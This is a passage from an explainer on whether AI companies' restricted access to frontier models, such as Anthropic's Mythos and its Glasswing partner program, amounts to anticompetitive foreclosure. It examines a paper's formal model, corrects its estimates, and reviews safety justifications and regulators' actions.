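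According to the paper, its proposed rule would have protected Windsurf, but Anthropic could have argued that a startup about to join OpenAI was not similarly situated to an independent one, and a court might have agreed. The rule would also be hard to apply to Glasswing. The security exception would probably let Anthropic keep Mythos from strangers, but it doesn't settle whether Anthropic may give the model to one careful bank and refuse another.

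### When foreclosure pays

An AI company that gives a competing customer worse service can win some of that customer's users, but it may lose the customer's fees. In a hypothetical example, an AI company makes a profit of $50,000 a month from the access fees of a customer that sells a coding tool. If the AI company slows the service, 600 users move to its own coding tool, which earns $20 a month from each, or $12,000 in total. But there is a 30% chance that the customer switches to another AI company, so the average loss is $15,000 a month, which is more than the gain. If the AI company earned $30 a month from each user instead, it would gain $18,000, and slowing the service would be profitable on average.

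Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, expresses this trade-off in a formal model. An AI company gives its own app better service than rival apps when

*αmS*(1 − *S* + *s*) > *pρη*/*q*

- *α* is the share of an app's quality that comes from the AI model.
- *m* is the company's profit margin on its own app.
- *S* is the market share of the company's app, and *s* is the share of each rival app.
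- *p* is the price of access.
- *ρ* is the chance that a rival buys access, and *η* measures how strongly that chance depends on the quality of service.
- *q* is the quality of service that rivals get, from 0 to 1.

The left side is the profit from winning customers, and the right side is the fees at risk. The temptation therefore grows with the profit on the company's own app and shrinks when access is expensive or rivals can easily leave.

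This conclusion is sensible, but the paper's estimates for particular companies don't follow from its formula. Besanson puts Google's gap in service quality at about 0.27, the largest of any company in the paper, using *α* = 0.8, *m* = 0.4 and 20 rivals. The gap equals the left side minus the right side, divided by a cost factor that the paper sets at 1. With 20 rivals, *S*(1 − *S* + *s*) can't exceed about 0.26, so the left side can't exceed 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.26, or about 0.08. Even if Google had no fees at risk, the gap therefore couldn't exceed about 0.08.

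With the paper's baseline values for fees, the right side is about 0.2, and the model predicts that Google wouldn't favor its own app at all. The estimate of 0.20 for OpenAI has a similar problem. Besanson describes the estimates as comparative rather than as measurements, but even the ranking is best read as the author's judgment.

No one has shown that Anthropic favors Claude Code, which by early 2026 had 54% of the market for AI programming tools. Besanson suggests checking for favoritism by sending the same requests through an AI company's own app and its API at the same time of day, then comparing speed, errors and available features over several months. The test would have to allow for harmless differences, such as extra instructions or stored answers in the company's own app.

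### The tier gap and partner exclusivity

Withholding a model is different from slowing a service, so Besanson adds two measures. The tier gap is the difference between the scores of the restricted model and the best ordinary model, divided by the restricted model's score. If the restricted model scores 80 on a test and the best ordinary model scores 56, the gap is 24/80, or 0.30. Partner exclusivity is the share of paying customers who can't use the restricted model. In the paper's model, raising either measure increases the AI company's gain from foreclosure, provided the other is above zero.

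For Mythos Preview, Besanson puts the tier gap in cybersecurity at 0.25 to 0.40 and exclusivity at 0.95. Multiplying the two gives a score of about 0.24 to 0.38. Besanson treats a score above 0.2 as a sign of discrimination, unless the company has been open enough about the restriction.

The figure of 0.95 can't be right by the paper's own definition. Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so an exclusivity of 0.95 would mean that about 15,000 of them had the model, but only about 50 organizations had it in April.

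| How to count exclusivity | Exclusivity | Product with a tier gap of 0.25–0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| The paper's figure | 0.95 | 0.24–0.38 |
| 50 partners among 300,000 customers | 0.9998 | 0.25–0.40 |
| 200 partners among 300,000 customers | 0.9993 | 0.25–0.40 |
| By spending, if partners account for 30% (invented) | 0.70 | 0.18–0.28 |

The correction barely changes the product, but it shows that exclusivity is a crude measure, since it hardly changed when Anthropic quadrupled Glasswing's membership in June. Weighting companies by spending would be more informative, because a few dozen very large companies can make up a significant part of a market. Mythos Preview could then fall on either side of the threshold.

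Exclusivity is also a poor guide to competitive harm among customers. Suppose one of ten competing banks has the model, so exclusivity among them is 0.9. If eight more get it, exclusivity falls to 0.1, but the last bank is worse off because nearly all its competitors now have the model. The product can suggest how much an AI company might gain from restricting access, but the Bundesbank was worried about possible losses to the excluded banks.

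The tier gap has changed even more since April, when it was the difference between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, the best Claude model available to ordinary customers. In June Anthropic released Fable 5, which *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide* (Harvey, 2026) describes as the first "Mythos-class" model for normal users. Because Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 differ only in their safeguards, the gap should now be close to zero for writing ordinary code or answering customers' questions.

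For security work, the gap now depends on what Fable's safeguards block. If Mythos completed 80 of 100 security tasks and Fable completed 68, the gap would be 0.15, below the threshold. If Fable refused half the tasks Mythos completed and finished the rest, the gap would be 0.5. Nobody seems to have published this comparison for a realistic mix of a bank's security tasks, so the April range remains out of date.

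A product above 0.2 is only one of Besanson's four criteria for regulating a company. The company's customers must also depend heavily on its models, find it hard to switch, and face competition from its products in several areas. The paper gives Anthropic's cybersecurity business 0.30 on the last criterion, below the required 0.5. That score might be higher now that Claude Security can use Mythos 5.

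Besanson also assumes that a company's advantage lasts as long as it withholds the model. This could be true if there were only one developer, but OpenAI had its own restricted security models within weeks. Customers of one developer can often switch to another, and many companies already use software that sends each request to whichever model they choose. These alternatives make foreclosure less profitable, but they don't remove the temptation.

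Open-weight models limit it further because no supplier can withdraw them. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that both companies have been warning policymakers about the risks of powerful open-weight models. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that a developer can't update safeguards or stop misuse once the weights are public. Critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, reply that extra scrutiny of open models could protect the largest companies from competition. Amodei is correct about safety, but OpenAI and Anthropic would also gain customers if the rules kept open models off the market.

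### The safety defense

The strongest justification for a restriction is that it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose, with invented figures, that releasing a model to everyone would lead to $10 billion in damage from cyberattacks, and that limiting it to partners would cost the economy $1 billion in lost competition. If the limit prevents 30% of the damage, it saves $3 billion and is worthwhile, but if it prevents only 5% because attackers soon get a similar model elsewhere, it saves $500 million, which is less than it costs.

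Besanson estimates that the yearly net effect of restricting cybersecurity models is between a loss of $5 billion and a gain of $5 billion, with zero as the central value. This range doesn't show whether the restrictions do more harm than good.

Developers have also overestimated such dangers before. Singh recalls that OpenAI held back GPT-2, an early language model, because it might be too dangerous, but its release didn't cause the large-scale harms OpenAI had feared. The case for caution is much stronger for Mythos Preview, since maintainers confirmed and fixed many of the flaws it found. That evidence supports limiting access for a while, but it doesn't show that Anthropic picked the right partners.

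Besanson would distinguish a real safety measure from foreclosure by requiring the AI company to publish its reasons, include everyone with a comparable legitimate need, and publish a path to release with technical conditions and regular reviews. Besanson's judgment that all three requirements were met in April 2026 was generous.

Anthropic meets the requirement to publish its reasons, since it explained the head start for defenders when it launched Glasswing. The reasons became less clear once the US government began approving recipients, because the government hasn't published its criteria. A European bank that failed to get Mythos 5 in July couldn't tell whether Anthropic or the US government had decided against it.

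In April, Anthropic didn't meet the requirement on comparable firms, which covers everyone with a comparable need. Several large US banks got the model while similar European banks didn't. Besanson points out that the partners included Google and Microsoft, which compete with Anthropic. This is good evidence against a plan to shut out competitors, though OpenAI wasn't a partner. Anthropic has come closer to meeting the requirement since October, when it published what applicants must prove. But it still lets early members into the top tier without a new review while making similar newcomers apply, which is hard to justify on safety grounds.

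The path to release is the hardest to judge. In April Anthropic committed to a broad release once it had suitable safeguards, and two months later it delivered a version of this with Fable 5. It has also published how organizations can qualify for the Mythos models. But it doesn't seem to have said what conditions would end the Mythos restrictions, or how often it will review them. Any such promise would also be less reliable than it looks, since the government suspended both models within days of the June release.

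On balance, Glasswing looks like a real safety measure with uneven membership rather than a scheme to weaken competitors. Anthropic could remove much of the remaining suspicion by reviewing old and new members under the same rules and letting an outside body decide on applications from Anthropic's competitors.

### What competition authorities have done

Nagel warned about competitive distortions, but no competition authority appears to have opened a case about Glasswing. The European talks with Anthropic were mainly about protecting banks from attacks, and the ECB acted as a bank supervisor when it asked for defense plans.

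In the US, companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it currently intends to challenge a planned collaboration. Singh recommends this for Glasswing. The department could examine how long the exclusive access should last, what information the partners may exchange, and whether they use the model only for security or also to improve their commercial products. A letter wouldn't rule out a later case, but it would make one less likely. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department quickly reviewed similar requests from medical suppliers that wanted to cooperate on protective equipment. In February 2026, it began a public inquiry with the FTC into new guidance on collaboration between competitors, with emerging technologies as one of the subjects.

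The closest formal action involves Meta, which in October 2025 changed its policy in a way that excluded other companies' AI assistants from WhatsApp, where it offers its own. In April 2026 the European Commission sent Meta new charges and said it intended to order the company to restore the other assistants' access on the earlier terms, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Konkurrenceretlig nyhedsoversigt nr 111* (2026), a Danish competition law bulletin. Meta had offered changes in March, but they didn't satisfy the Commission.

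WhatsApp is a way to reach customers and not an AI model, so the case wouldn't settle how Anthropic or OpenAI must treat the companies they supply. The Commission's planned use of interim measures, which take effect before an investigation ends, matters more than the precedent. Besanson estimates that ordinary antitrust cases take five to ten years. At the 2026 pace of one new model about every 66 days, a company that lost access on the day a five-year case began would have missed roughly 27 releases by the time it won.
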